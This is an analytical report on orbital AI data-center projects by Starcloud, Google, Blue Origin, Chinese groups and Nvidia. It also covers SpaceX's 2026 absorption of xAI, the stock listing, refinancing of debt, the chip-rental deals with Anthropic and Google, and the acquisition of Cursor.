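Starcloud, founded in 2024 near Seattle, has launched one satellite. Starcloud-1 launched on a SpaceX rocket on 2 November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Sacra puts the satellite's weight at about 60 kilograms.

In December the satellite answered questions using Gemma, a smaller relative of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Anyone can download Gemma, which Starcloud calls "a version of Gemini". Starcloud also trained nanoGPT, a deliberately simple language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and says this was the first time a spacecraft had trained a language model. A team led by Oxford researchers had trained a small image classifier aboard a satellite by 2023, so the broader claim that nanoGPT was the first AI model of any kind trained in space is wrong.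 Gemma was also not the first language model to run in space, because the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had run one on the International Space Station in 2024.

Google had tested its chips in a proton beam, whereas Starcloud showed that an ordinary data center chip could survive a launch and work in orbit for at least several weeks. Starcloud's summary of the mission does not include running times or error rates, and a few weeks of operation is too short to show whether chips will last five years.

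The satellite also tested power and cooling only on a very small scale. An H100 draws at most about 0.7 kilowatts, so the satellite weighed at least 86 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, about six times the figure SpaceX advertises for AI1. Small satellites weigh more per kilowatt because even one chip needs a frame, a radio and a control system.

Starcloud has booked shared flights in 2027 for two larger, 8-kilowatt satellites, as Dina reported in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (2026). The satellites will run trained models for customers that include US government agencies. Boyle reported in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (2026) that the space company Firefly is due to carry a Starcloud prototype to lunar orbit in 2028.

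Starcloud's long-term plan is for 88,000 satellites with a total of 20 gigawatts. That averages 227 kilowatts per satellite, 28 times as much as each of the two satellites booked for 2027. Particle News reported that Starcloud has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate the full constellation in dawn-dusk orbits roughly 600 to 850 kilometers up.

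Starcloud has far too little money for this. It raised $250 million in August 2026 at a $2.3 billion valuation, bringing its total funding to $450 million. At Forethought's price for computing hardware, the chips alone for 20 gigawatts would cost $512 billion. The valuation had roughly doubled since March, but investors could accept it without believing in the full plan. A 2 or 3 percent chance that Starcloud will one day be worth $100 billion would roughly justify it, before allowing for the wait and for the new shares Starcloud would have to sell in the meantime.

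### Google, Blue Origin and Amazon

For its Suncatcher project, Google and Planet, an American satellite imaging company, plan to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. The prototypes are meant to test Google's AI chips and the laser links between satellites. The 81-satellite formation in Google's paper is still only a design study.

In November 2026 Google ordered a Suncatcher launch on New Glenn, the heavy-lift rocket of Jeff Bezos's space company Blue Origin, according to Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*. New Glenn can carry about 45 tons to low orbit, so Google probably plans to launch something larger than a pair of small test satellites. The order is a stronger sign of Google's commitment than the research paper was, but it is small compared with the roughly $91 billion in capital expenditures that its parent, Alphabet,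 made in 2025, mostly on servers and data centers on the ground.

In March 2026, Blue Origin applied to the FCC for Project Sunrise, an orbital data center network of up to 51,600 satellites. Apart from SpaceX, Blue Origin is the only American company with both a heavy rocket in service and a plan on this scale. But its rocket, New Glenn, first reached orbit in January 2025 and has flown only a tiny fraction as often as Falcon 9. Blue Origin would need to launch it far more often to build the network.

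Amazon, a separate company that Bezos founded, has been openly skeptical of orbital data centers. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud computing business, said in February 2026 that they were a long way off, partly because the world had too few rockets. Amazon also asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application for a million satellites. Amazon has an interest in that decision because its own satellite internet network competes with Starlink, but Garman's doubts still deserve some weight. Amazon is one of the world's largest builders of data centers and would have good reason to put them in orbit if it thought this would save money.

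The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had held talks that year about investing in Stoke Space, a startup near Seattle that is developing a fully reusable rocket. The investments could eventually have given OpenAI control, but the talks had ended by the time of the report. In February 2026 Altman called the idea of orbital data centers "ridiculous" under current conditions and said they would not matter at scale this decade. The remark is partly a dig at SpaceX, since Altman and Musk are bitter rivals, and it came after Altman had seriously looked into the business himself.

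### Aetherflux, Axiom and Kepler

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the stock trading app Robinhood, started Aetherflux to collect solar power in space and beam it to the ground with infrared lasers. In December 2025 the company announced that it would also use the power in orbit to run AI chips, with its first data center satellite due in the first quarter of 2027. Computing in orbit avoids the losses from converting electricity into a laser beam and back, but Aetherflux then has to deal with the heat from the chips.

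Axiom Space, a Houston company that is building a commercial space station, has been more cautious. It sent a small data processing unit to the International Space Station in August 2025 and two computing nodes to low orbit in January 2026. The nodes traveled with ten satellites from Kepler Communications, a Canadian company that relays data between spacecraft by laser.

Kepler's ten satellites carry Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, small processors designed for robots and other machines, and lasers connect the satellites into one network, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026). The network has roughly 40 modules that each draw a few tens of watts, for a total of perhaps 1 to 3 kilowatts of computing. That is more than Starcloud-1 had, but Kepler's processors are much too weak to serve a large language model.

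Axiom and Kepler have a plausible business that doesn't depend on Starship. A satellite that monitors wildfires can send a warning and a location within minutes if its images are processed in orbit. Otherwise, it might have to wait until it passes a ground station and then transmit gigabytes of images. Customers may pay well for the faster warning, which a data center on the ground can't provide, but computing in orbit has no such advantage for an ordinary chatbot.

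### China's constellations

China had a computing network in orbit before any of the American companies. On 14 May 2025 a Long March rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the satellite company ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the Zhejiang provincial government. The satellites exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits a second and carry an AI model with 8 billion parameters, mainly for analyzing images in orbit.

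The 12 satellites together can reportedly perform 5,000 trillion calculations a second. If that refers to the low-precision arithmetic that chip makers usually quote, it is about what two or three H100s can do. If the satellites' processors are about as efficient as Nvidia's Jetson modules, they would draw roughly a kilowatt in total. ADA Space has also reported that in November 2025 it ran Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in orbit. Sending up a question and getting the answer back took under two minutes, which is far too slow for a chatbot but showed that the model worked.

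ADA Space plans to have 1,000 satellites by 2030 and 2,800 by 2035. When the project began, its stated goal was a million trillion calculations a second, equivalent to about 500 H100s on the same assumption. SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic about 650 times that many chips on the ground. The Chinese constellation may prove useful for satellite data, but with that much computing power it would not be an alternative to xAI's data centers.

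Beijing's city government backs a more ambitious plan to reach 200 kilowatts in a dawn-dusk orbit by 2027 and more than a gigawatt by 2035. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the main state-owned maker of rockets and spacecraft, said in January 2026 that it would build "gigawatt-class" computing infrastructure in space within five years. These official targets may be difficult to meet. China's chief disadvantage was in launching. Two new Chinese rockets reached orbit in December 2025, but both failed to land their boosters.

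China's projects are harder to interpret as evidence about the cost of orbital computing because the state is involved. A government may want computers in orbit for surveillance or military communications, or to keep up with the United States, and it can keep funding them without making a profit.

### Nvidia sells to everyone

Nvidia supplies nearly all the American projects except Google's. It announced a space version of its Vera Rubin hardware in March 2026, and on 1 December it introduced Kyber Galaxy, which it designed with SpaceX. NVIDIA (2026) describes the collaboration as the basis for a standard design that other space companies could also use, so Nvidia can sell the product to SpaceX's competitors.

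Kyber Galaxy weighs about half a ton, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). TechSpot could not tell whether that includes any of the radiators. Half a ton is about a quarter of the 2.1 tons implied for the whole AI1 satellite, or 3.3 kilograms for each of its 150 kilowatts. That leaves about 11 kilograms per kilowatt for the solar panels, structure, lasers and most or all of the cooling system. The lightest existing panels and radiators in Turyshev's figures come to about 15 kilograms per kilowatt, so SpaceX will need considerably lighter ones.

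Nvidia has not disclosed the system's power draw, named any customer besides SpaceX or given a firm delivery date. In August 2026 the companies were aiming for a first launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and larger numbers in 2028, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026). Musk has since brought the launch forward to the third quarter.

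Nvidia's interest is weak evidence that orbital data centers will be profitable. According to its product page, Nvidia provides the computers, while its partners provide the spacecraft, solar panels, cooling, communications and launch. The partners therefore take on nearly everything that makes orbit more expensive than the ground. Nvidia gets paid for its chips whether they are used in orbit or on the ground. It also bought a stake in Starcloud in August.

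### Kilowatts flown and gigawatts promised

| Project | Computing power flown | Next dated step | Long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | At most 0.7 kW | 16 kW on two satellites in 2027 | 20 GW |
| Three-Body constellation | Roughly 1 kW, estimated | 1,000 satellites by 2030 | 2,800 satellites by 2035 |
| Beijing's project | None reported | 200 kW by 2027 | More than 1 GW by 2035 |
| SpaceX | No AI1 satellites yet | First AI1, 150 kW at peak, in the third quarter of 2027 | 100 GW a year |

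Even with Kepler's network included, these projects have demonstrated a few kilowatts of computing, about what a household oven uses. xAI's data centers on the ground had 1.4 gigawatts by August 2026, several hundred thousand times as much. Starcloud's full constellation would need 1.25 million times the power of its two 2027 satellites. A single working AI1 would have about nine times the peak power of those two satellites combined and would test whether a satellite can cool a full rack of chips. Beijing's 2027 target is higher still, at 200 kilowatts.

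The rival projects are decent evidence that the engineering is not absurd. Google has its own chips, plenty of money and no need to please Musk, and its engineers still thought the idea worth testing. The projects are much weaker evidence that orbital computing will be profitable. Two prototypes cost Google very little, and they would be worth building even if it thought the idea would probably fail, because it could lose far more by being years behind a successful SpaceX. Some of the later investment may also be a response to SpaceX. Investors who doubled Starcloud's valuation after the merger were perhaps relying on Musk's judgment, in which case their investment is not independent evidence for the idea.

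### Competitors that need SpaceX's rockets

Many of the companies hoping to compete with SpaceX in orbit are also its customers. SpaceX launched Starcloud-1 and the Kepler satellites. Starcloud designed its planned third satellite, of about 200 kilowatts, to fit the dispenser that releases Starlink satellites from Starship. Muon Space, a Californian satellite maker, is planning a flat-packing data center satellite that would fill Starship's cargo bay, according to Aviation Week's *Muon Space Plans ‘Starship-Class’ Orbital Data Center* (2026).

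Their dependence could get worse. Dina reports that Falcon 9 is due to retire in 2028 and that Starcloud has reserved part of its new funding for launches it has not yet secured. If Starship flights are scarce by then, SpaceX will have to choose between carrying its own AI satellites and a competitor's.

SpaceX could also use its launch prices to put competitors at a disadvantage. If a Starship launch cost SpaceX $100 a kilogram and it charged other companies $500, a satellite weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt would cost them $4,000 more per kilowatt to launch, or $800 a year over five years. That is more than the roughly $630 per kilowatt a ground operator pays for electricity each year, so orbit might be competitive for SpaceX but too expensive for its launch customers.

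SpaceX has usually been willing to launch competitors' satellites. It launched satellites for the internet provider OneWeb after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut OneWeb off from Russian rockets, and it has launched Amazon's too, although both compete with Starlink. Refusing them would have given up revenue and invited an antitrust complaint. But Falcon 9 flew often enough to serve them without delaying Starlink much, and Starship may not have that much spare capacity for years.

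SpaceX also leads in licensing. On 25 November 2026, it received the first US authorization for a network designed to process data in orbit, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). Starcloud and Blue Origin therefore did not yet have approval for their own constellations, though the FCC's decision makes it harder to argue against such networks in principle.

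Google's order from Blue Origin gives it a second source of launches. Google has also owned a stake in SpaceX since 2015, so if SpaceX dominated orbital computing, Google would lose some business but its SpaceX shares would gain value. Starcloud has no such hedge, and if SpaceX raises its launch prices, Starcloud's main American alternative for heavy launches is Blue Origin, which has applied to build a competing constellation.

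## February to June 2026: reorganization, prospectus and stock market listing

When SpaceX took over xAI, its first AI satellite was more than a year from launch, so its early decisions concerned staff, debts and data centers on the ground. SpaceX had little time, because it filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 April 2026, two months after the merger, as Axios reported.

### The co-founders leave

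In February xAI, which had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, laid off some of its staff and reorganized the rest into four development teams. Several of the researchers who had founded the company with Musk left around that time. Guodong Zhang, who ran the team behind Grok's image generator, and Zihang Dai left in early March, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing xAI. Ross Nordeen left later that month, after which none of Musk's eleven co-founders remained.

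In a March post quoted by Bloomberg Law, Musk explained that xAI had not been built right the first time and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The statement was awkward because SpaceX had paid $250 billion for the company a few weeks earlier. Musk had run xAI since its founding, so he can hardly have learned of its problems only after the sale.

On 10 April Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president of Starlink, became xAI's president. His background was in satellites rather than language models, which suited a business whose data centers were turning out to be its most valuable assets. Anthony Armstrong, the former Morgan Stanley banker who had run xAI's finances since the previous autumn, left. In May Musk announced that xAI would stop operating as a separate company and that Grok and X would become SpaceX's AI division.

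SpaceX looked outside the company for some of the software talent it now lacked. In April it made a deal with Cursor, a San Francisco company whose AI tool helps programmers write code. SpaceX would supply computing power, the two would work on Grok together, and SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX said it would owe $10 billion in fees if it did not buy Cursor. It exercised the option on 16 June. Unlike xAI, Cursor did not belong to Musk, and the number of shares it received would depend on SpaceX's public share price over seven trading days.

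### Cheaper debt

On 2 March, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was telling lenders to X and xAI that they would be repaid in full. The $17.5 billion debt matches the combined total of the Twitter loans and xAI's own loans and notes in SpaceX's accounts for the end of 2025. Bloomberg's sources did not know where the money would come from.

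Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) reported in April that SpaceX had taken out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that funds a company until it can raise long-term money. If SpaceX did not repay the loan in time, the lenders could require it to use the proceeds of its listing to do so.

The interest rate on the new debt was 4.58 percent at the end of March, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. Interest on the $17.5 billion of old debt had averaged about 11.5 percent, or $2 billion a year. At the new rate, interest on the same amount was $800 million a year.

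The merger had kept xAI's old debts inside a subsidiary, so the lenders could not pursue SpaceX for them. In return for the lower interest rate, SpaceX itself now owed the money, and Starlink's profits could be used to repay it. This exposed SpaceX's shareholders to the risk of xAI's earlier borrowing.

Early repayment probably also had a one-time cost. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, published for European buyers, reports an operating loss of $1.9 billion and a net loss of $4.3 billion for the first quarter. Ordinary interest on the old debts would explain only about $500 million of the difference.

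On 23 June, less than two weeks after the listing, SpaceX (2026) priced $25 billion of bonds and said it would use them to repay the bridge loan in full. The bonds came in five parts, from $7 billion due in 2031 at 5.35 percent to $3.5 billion due in 2056 at 6.65 percent. Together they cost $1.46 billion a year in interest, an average of nearly 5.9 percent. That is more than the bridge loan cost, but SpaceX no longer had to raise $20 billion at short notice. At the bonds' average rate, interest on xAI's and X's old debt of $17.5 billion is about $1 billion a year, half what it was before the merger.

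SpaceX had about $100.8 billion in cash, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX taps the bond market for the first time to fund AI*, enough to repay the bridge loan five times over. But it had spent $10.1 billion on data centers, rockets, satellites and other equipment in the first quarter, $7.7 billion of it on AI. At that pace, the cash would last about two and a half years if the rest of the business broke even. Other AI companies were also borrowing heavily. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) cites JPMorgan analysts who counted $165 billion of bonds tied to data centers and chips in less than half a year, $27 billion more than in all of 2025.

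The three big rating agencies rated SpaceX well within investment grade, the range for borrowers they consider unlikely to default. The stock fell about 8 percent on the news.

### Renting chips to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting large parts of xAI's data centers to other AI companies. The first customer was Anthropic, at $1.25 billion a month. According to the prospectus, Anthropic gets about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1, the original Memphis data center, and the newer Colossus II. Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and would supply 300 megawatts, so roughly 100,000 of its chips must be in Colossus II. Some accounts, relying on that announcement, treat $1.25 billion as the rent for Colossus 1 alone.

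Google followed on 5 June, a week before the listing. It agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Babu (2026), in *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*. The chips are meant to power Google's Gemini models, according to *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). At full rates, the two contracts bring in:

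12 × ($1.25 billion + $0.92 billion) = $26.0 billion a year

The AI segment, which includes xAI, Grok and X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. The rent would be about eight times that amount and almost 40 percent more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue. Either customer's full monthly fee is more than the segment's $818 million in revenue for the first quarter of 2026.

However, the two customers have promised far less than the headline totals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's contract, which runs to May 2029, would bring in nearly $45 billion. But either side can end it on 90 days' notice. The first public version of the prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave no minimum period. According to the June amendment, notice can be given only after the first three months. Under Google's contract, the notice period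 can start after 31 December 2026. Google can also end the contract immediately, or pay proportionally less, if SpaceX fails to provide all the chips by 30 September and does not catch up within a month.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Nvidia chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Fee per chip per month | $3,850 | $8,360 |
| Months at the full fee | July 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
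| Total at the full fee | $43.8 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Earliest end with 90 days' notice | About November 2026 | About the end of March 2027 |
| Full monthly fees due by then | About $5 billion | About $5.5 billion |

If Anthropic's three months began in early May, the two companies had firmly committed to about $10.5 billion in full monthly fees, a seventh of the $74 billion total. Both also owed reduced fees while SpaceX was connecting their chips. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors (2026), makes a similar point about Google's contract and adds that SpaceX must spend the money needed to earn the fees before it receives them.

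The short notice also protects SpaceX, which can take the chips back for Grok. SpaceX said that it had enough computing power for its own models even after renting out this much, and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the rented computing power as unused capacity. If that is right, xAI had built far more than Grok needed. Another possibility is that Anthropic could make more money from the chips than xAI could, and was willing to pay accordingly. Either explanation reflects poorly on Grok but suggests that xAI's data centers are valuable.

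The short seller Jim Chanos argued that xAI was turning from a developer of advanced AI into a landlord for chips, a commodity business that stock markets value much less highly. That may prove true once chips are plentiful, but in mid-2026 the fees were high. At the $30,000 to $40,000 per chip that Space Insider used for its estimates, 325,000 chips would cost $9.8 billion to $13 billion. Anthropic's fees for a full year come to $15 billion. Power, buildings and networks cost extra, and newer chips may be more expensive, but a business that can recover the price of its chips in about a year is doing well. Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, probably because the chips it rents are newer.

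### The listing of 12 June

SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May. On 3 June it announced that it expected to sell 555,555,555 shares at $135 each. Companies going public usually give a price range and set the final price after their banks have gauged demand from investors. SpaceX named a single price before its meetings with investors began and kept to it. Outside buyers could not negotiate the price, but they could refuse it, which the minority shareholders of xAI and SpaceX had not been able to do in February.

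The sale raised $75 billion and valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, both records for an initial public offering, Reuters (2026) reported. The banks then used their option to buy another 83,333,333 shares:

638,888,888 × $135 = $86.25 billion

SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the total as $85.7 billion. The difference is close to the banks' expected fees of about $500 million, so SpaceX had probably subtracted them.

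Trading began on 12 June, and the shares closed at about $161, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). They closed the second session at $192.50.

Those early prices reflected SpaceX's business less reliably than a normal market price would, because only about 5 percent of the company's shares were on sale and some of the demand was automatic. In March, Nasdaq had changed its rules so that very large, newly listed companies could join its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of at least three months. Funds that copy the index would then have to buy SpaceX shares whatever the price, and other investors could buy first in the hope of selling to them.

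### A market of $28.5 trillion

SpaceX told investors that it had identified the largest "total addressable market" in human history, at $28.5 trillion. That figure is close to the annual output of the United States economy. A total addressable market is an estimate of what customers could spend on a type of product, not a forecast of one company's sales.

| Market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of the total |
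|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | 1% |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| AI software for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |

AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of this, or 93 percent, including advertising, which SpaceX's accounts count as AI. The AI segment's 2025 revenue was about one eight-thousandth of that amount. Most of the total is business software, a market where Grok had few large customers. SpaceX's two big AI contracts were in infrastructure, a market it estimated to be about a tenth as large.

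The prospectus also showed that the AI segment had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter. Without that loss, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $500 million.

### Underwriters and independent valuers

At $1.77 trillion, SpaceX was selling for about 95 times its 2025 revenue, so buyers had to expect enormous growth. The lead underwriters (the banks that sold the shares) were Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and both forecast such growth. Goldman privately projected revenue of $474 billion in 2030, or growth of 91 percent a year, and Morgan Stanley forecast $330 billion, or 78 percent a year.

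Rockets and Starlink could not plausibly supply most of the $330 billion that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2030. If both grew by 50 percent every year, about as fast as Starlink grew in 2025, they would bring in $118 billion in 2030. AI would have to supply the other $212 billion, about eight times the annual rent from Anthropic and Google.

Independent valuers put SpaceX's worth well below its value at the offer price, mainly because they expected less from AI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the rocket, Starlink and AI businesses separately and estimated a total of about $1.3 trillion. He did not find it plausible that xAI, with its large losses, would win a significant share of a $26 trillion market. Morningstar's estimate was $780 billion, less than half the company's value at the offer price. Its analysts saw no clear competitive advantage at xAI and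 a risk that it would destroy value. In their "moonshot" scenario, to which they gave a 7 percent chance, SpaceX was worth $1.97 trillion, only 11 percent more than at the offer price.

| | Value of SpaceX |
|---|---|
| Morningstar's estimate | $780 billion |
| Merger, February 2026 | $1.25 trillion |
| Damodaran's estimate | About $1.3 trillion |
| Offer price, 11 June | $1.77 trillion |
| Morningstar's best scenario | $1.97 trillion |
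| Close on the first day | $2.1 trillion |

PitchBook (2026), a research firm that gave weight to the rental contracts, also found the $135 offer price above its valuation range, even though it forecast $16.3 billion in AI infrastructure revenue for 2026. Full monthly fees from Anthropic and Google for that year come to only $10.3 billion, so the forecast must have included substantial other AI revenue.

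The underwriters had a reason to be optimistic, since their job was to sell the shares. Morgan Stanley had also arranged much of X's and xAI's borrowing. Damodaran and Morningstar earned nothing from the sale, which makes them more trustworthy, though not necessarily right, and their estimates differ by more than $500 billion. Both sides were guessing about revenue from products that mostly did not exist yet.

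### Did xAI raise the price?

For SpaceX's earlier shareholders, what matters is the price per share, because xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Before the merger SpaceX had the equivalent of about 9.5 billion of today's shares. At the offer price, those are worth:

9.5 billion × $135 = $1.28 trillion

The merger lowered the price of each SpaceX share if the company could have listed without xAI at a valuation above $1.28 trillion, and raised it if the valuation would have been lower.

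The evidence is mixed on whether acquiring xAI benefited SpaceX's earlier shareholders. Investors had valued SpaceX alone at $800 billion in December, and the merger valued it at $1 trillion. Judged by those valuations, the acquisition benefited them. But before the merger, the banks competing to manage the listing had reportedly suggested more than $1.5 trillion, which is at least $158 a share. If they were right, the acquisition cost the earlier shareholders at least 15 percent of their shares' value. The banks' estimates were probably too high, so a standalone listing near the break-even point, where the acquisition would have made no difference to those shareholders, seems as likely as one at either extreme.

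The acquisition may also have affected SpaceX's share price differently from the value of its business. Investors in June were eager for AI, and xAI gave SpaceX two famous customers and a market more than 13 times as large as its other two combined. It also brought losses, lawsuits and $7.7 billion of capital expenditure in one quarter. Someone who agreed with Morningstar could think that xAI had raised the price but made the company worse.

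### What the filing left out

On 16 June, four days after trading began, SOC Investment Group wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. SOC, the adviser to union pension funds that had questioned the value of xAI's assets, complained that SpaceX had left important facts about xAI out of its prospectus. According to Bloomberg Law, SOC pointed out that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. The amended filing of 3 June did not mention this, even in its section on events since the end of 2025, which discussed the merger. It also omitted Musk's post about rebuilding xAI. In the filing, SpaceX warned only in general terms of "changes in personnel" in the AI business.

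SOC was right that the omission mattered, because SpaceX was asking investors to believe in an AI market worth $26.5 trillion after all the researchers who had founded its AI company had left. The news had reported the departures, but a prospectus should not rely on investors having read about them elsewhere.

SOC argues less convincingly that the departures should have prompted SpaceX to test xAI's assets for a loss in value. SpaceX had recorded no new goodwill for xAI's team. Most of xAI's recent spending had gone into data centers and chips, which do not lose value when researchers resign, and Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use some of them. The departures are much more relevant to whether $250 billion was a fair price.

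## June to December 2026: results as a listed company

The AI segment's revenue grew from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. Most of the increase was rent from Anthropic.

### AI revenue, losses and spending

SpaceX (2026) published its second-quarter results on 4 August, its first as a listed company. It reported third-quarter results on 20 October. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the AI figures from that filing.

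| 2026, $ millions | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising on X | 343 | 367 | 538 |
| AI solutions and infrastructure | 475 | 2,194 | 7,022 |
| **AI segment revenue** | 818 | 2,561 | 7,560 |
| Anthropic's part of it (estimate) | 0 | 1,520 | 5,030 |
| AI segment operating result | −2,469 | −1,257 | Small profit |
| AI segment capital expenditure | 7,723 | 15,828 | 16,444 |
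| SpaceX revenue | 4,694 | 7,814 | 14,580 |
| SpaceX operating result | −1,943 | −143 | 2,790 |
| SpaceX net result | −4,276 | −541 | 4,400 |

"AI solutions and infrastructure" combines rented computing with subscriptions to X and Grok, access to X's data and, from mid-August, Cursor's sales. SpaceX does not report Grok's revenue separately.

The estimates for Anthropic rest on a rule that companies must disclose any customer that supplies more than a tenth of their revenue, though not its name. SpaceX's "Customer B" accounted for 19.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter (The Next Web, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, 2026) and 34.5 percent in the third. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026) reported that Bloomberg had identified the customer as Anthropic.

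In the second quarter, new cloud contracts added $1.6 billion of revenue, nearly all of it from Anthropic. This was 62 percent of the segment's total. Grok and X brought in the other $960 million, including $367 million from advertising. Revenue from subscriptions and data sales grew about 25 percent from the first quarter to the second, but advertising revenue was 14 percent lower than a year earlier.

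The split is less certain for the third quarter because SpaceX did not say how much Google and the AI startup Reflection AI paid to rent chips. Anthropic's rent alone made up about two-thirds of the segment's revenue. If revenue from subscriptions and data sales did not fall, rent was at most 85 percent of the total, and Grok, X and Cursor brought in at least $1.1 billion.

The AI segment made its first operating profit that quarter, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨, 2026). That profit was probably below $1 billion. Starlink's segment supplied $2.37 billion of SpaceX's $2.79 billion operating profit, so AI and rockets together made about $420 million. AI therefore earned about $420 million if the rockets broke even, or about $960 million if they lost as much as in the second quarter.

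SpaceX's net profit of $4.4 billion overstates how well the business did. It was $1.6 billion higher than the operating profit, even though SpaceX had interest to pay, so a good part of it must have come from outside its operations, such as from a tax benefit or a gain on investments. SpaceX lost only about $3.4 billion in the whole second half of 2025, so the $5.5 billion that Gerut gives as the loss a year earlier is probably the loss attributable to shareholders in the first half of 2026.

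### Cash and debt

The AI segment has continued to use up cash despite making a profit. It burned $14.7 billion in the second quarter, more than the $14.0 billion it burned in all of 2025, on the rough measure used earlier for xAI (capital expenditure less adjusted EBITDA). Its capital expenditure for the first nine months of 2026 was $40 billion, about three times the figure for the previous year.

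SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, nearly all of it from the listing and the bond sale. Its cash alone was $93.5 billion then and, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), $51.3 billion three months later. That decrease of about $42 billion is more than twice the quarter's capital expenditure of $19.6 billion, but SpaceX may have moved some of the money into securities rather than spent it.

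Debt, including finance leases, rose from $22.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $39.4 billion at the end of June. Debt to related parties tripled over the same period to $13.3 billion. At the end of 2025, it had exactly equaled the amount of the chip deal with Valor, the firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. Related-party debt made up a third of the total in June but accounted for more than half of the second quarter's interest, $327 million out of $629 million. That interest was equivalent to about 10 percent a year, while the bonds SpaceX sold in June cost less than 6 percent. SpaceX had replaced xAI's expensive bank loans but was still taking on more high-interest debt to Valor.

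More borrowing is likely. On 26 October the Chinese news site that carried 杨's report also reported Musk as saying that SpaceX had completed $40 billion of debt financing for chips. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and debt from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. However, the 2025 debt figure seems to be SpaceX's total liabilities, which are more than twice its debt.

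### The purchase of Cursor

On 14 August 2026 SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, became xAI's chief product officer.

SpaceX owed Cursor's owners a fixed $60 billion but paid it in shares, so a lower share price meant handing over more of the company. At the June peak of $211 a share, $60 billion came to 284 million shares, and at the summer's low of about $105 it came to 571 million. SpaceX had 405 million more shares in mid-October than at the end of June, so Cursor's owners probably received about 3 percent of the company, compared with the roughly 20 percent that xAI's owners received in February.

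The Cursor deal gives SpaceX's shareholders two protections that the xAI merger did not. The sellers were independent of Musk, so both sides had a reason to bargain. Unlike with xAI, SpaceX must also record goodwill for Cursor, so its accounts should eventually show a loss if it overpaid.

xAI wanted Cursor for its customers, because Grok had few in business software, the largest part of the market SpaceX had described to investors. Cursor also helped xAI train Grok 4.5, which was released in July and designed for coding, office work and tasks with many steps.

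But Cursor also depended on xAI's rivals, because part of its appeal was that programmers could choose among several companies' models. In August OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing "our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". Musk had testified in April, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had partly used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing models. OpenAI's concern was reasonable, because a coding tool owned by xAI would receive a great many answers from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI also had its own coding product to protect.

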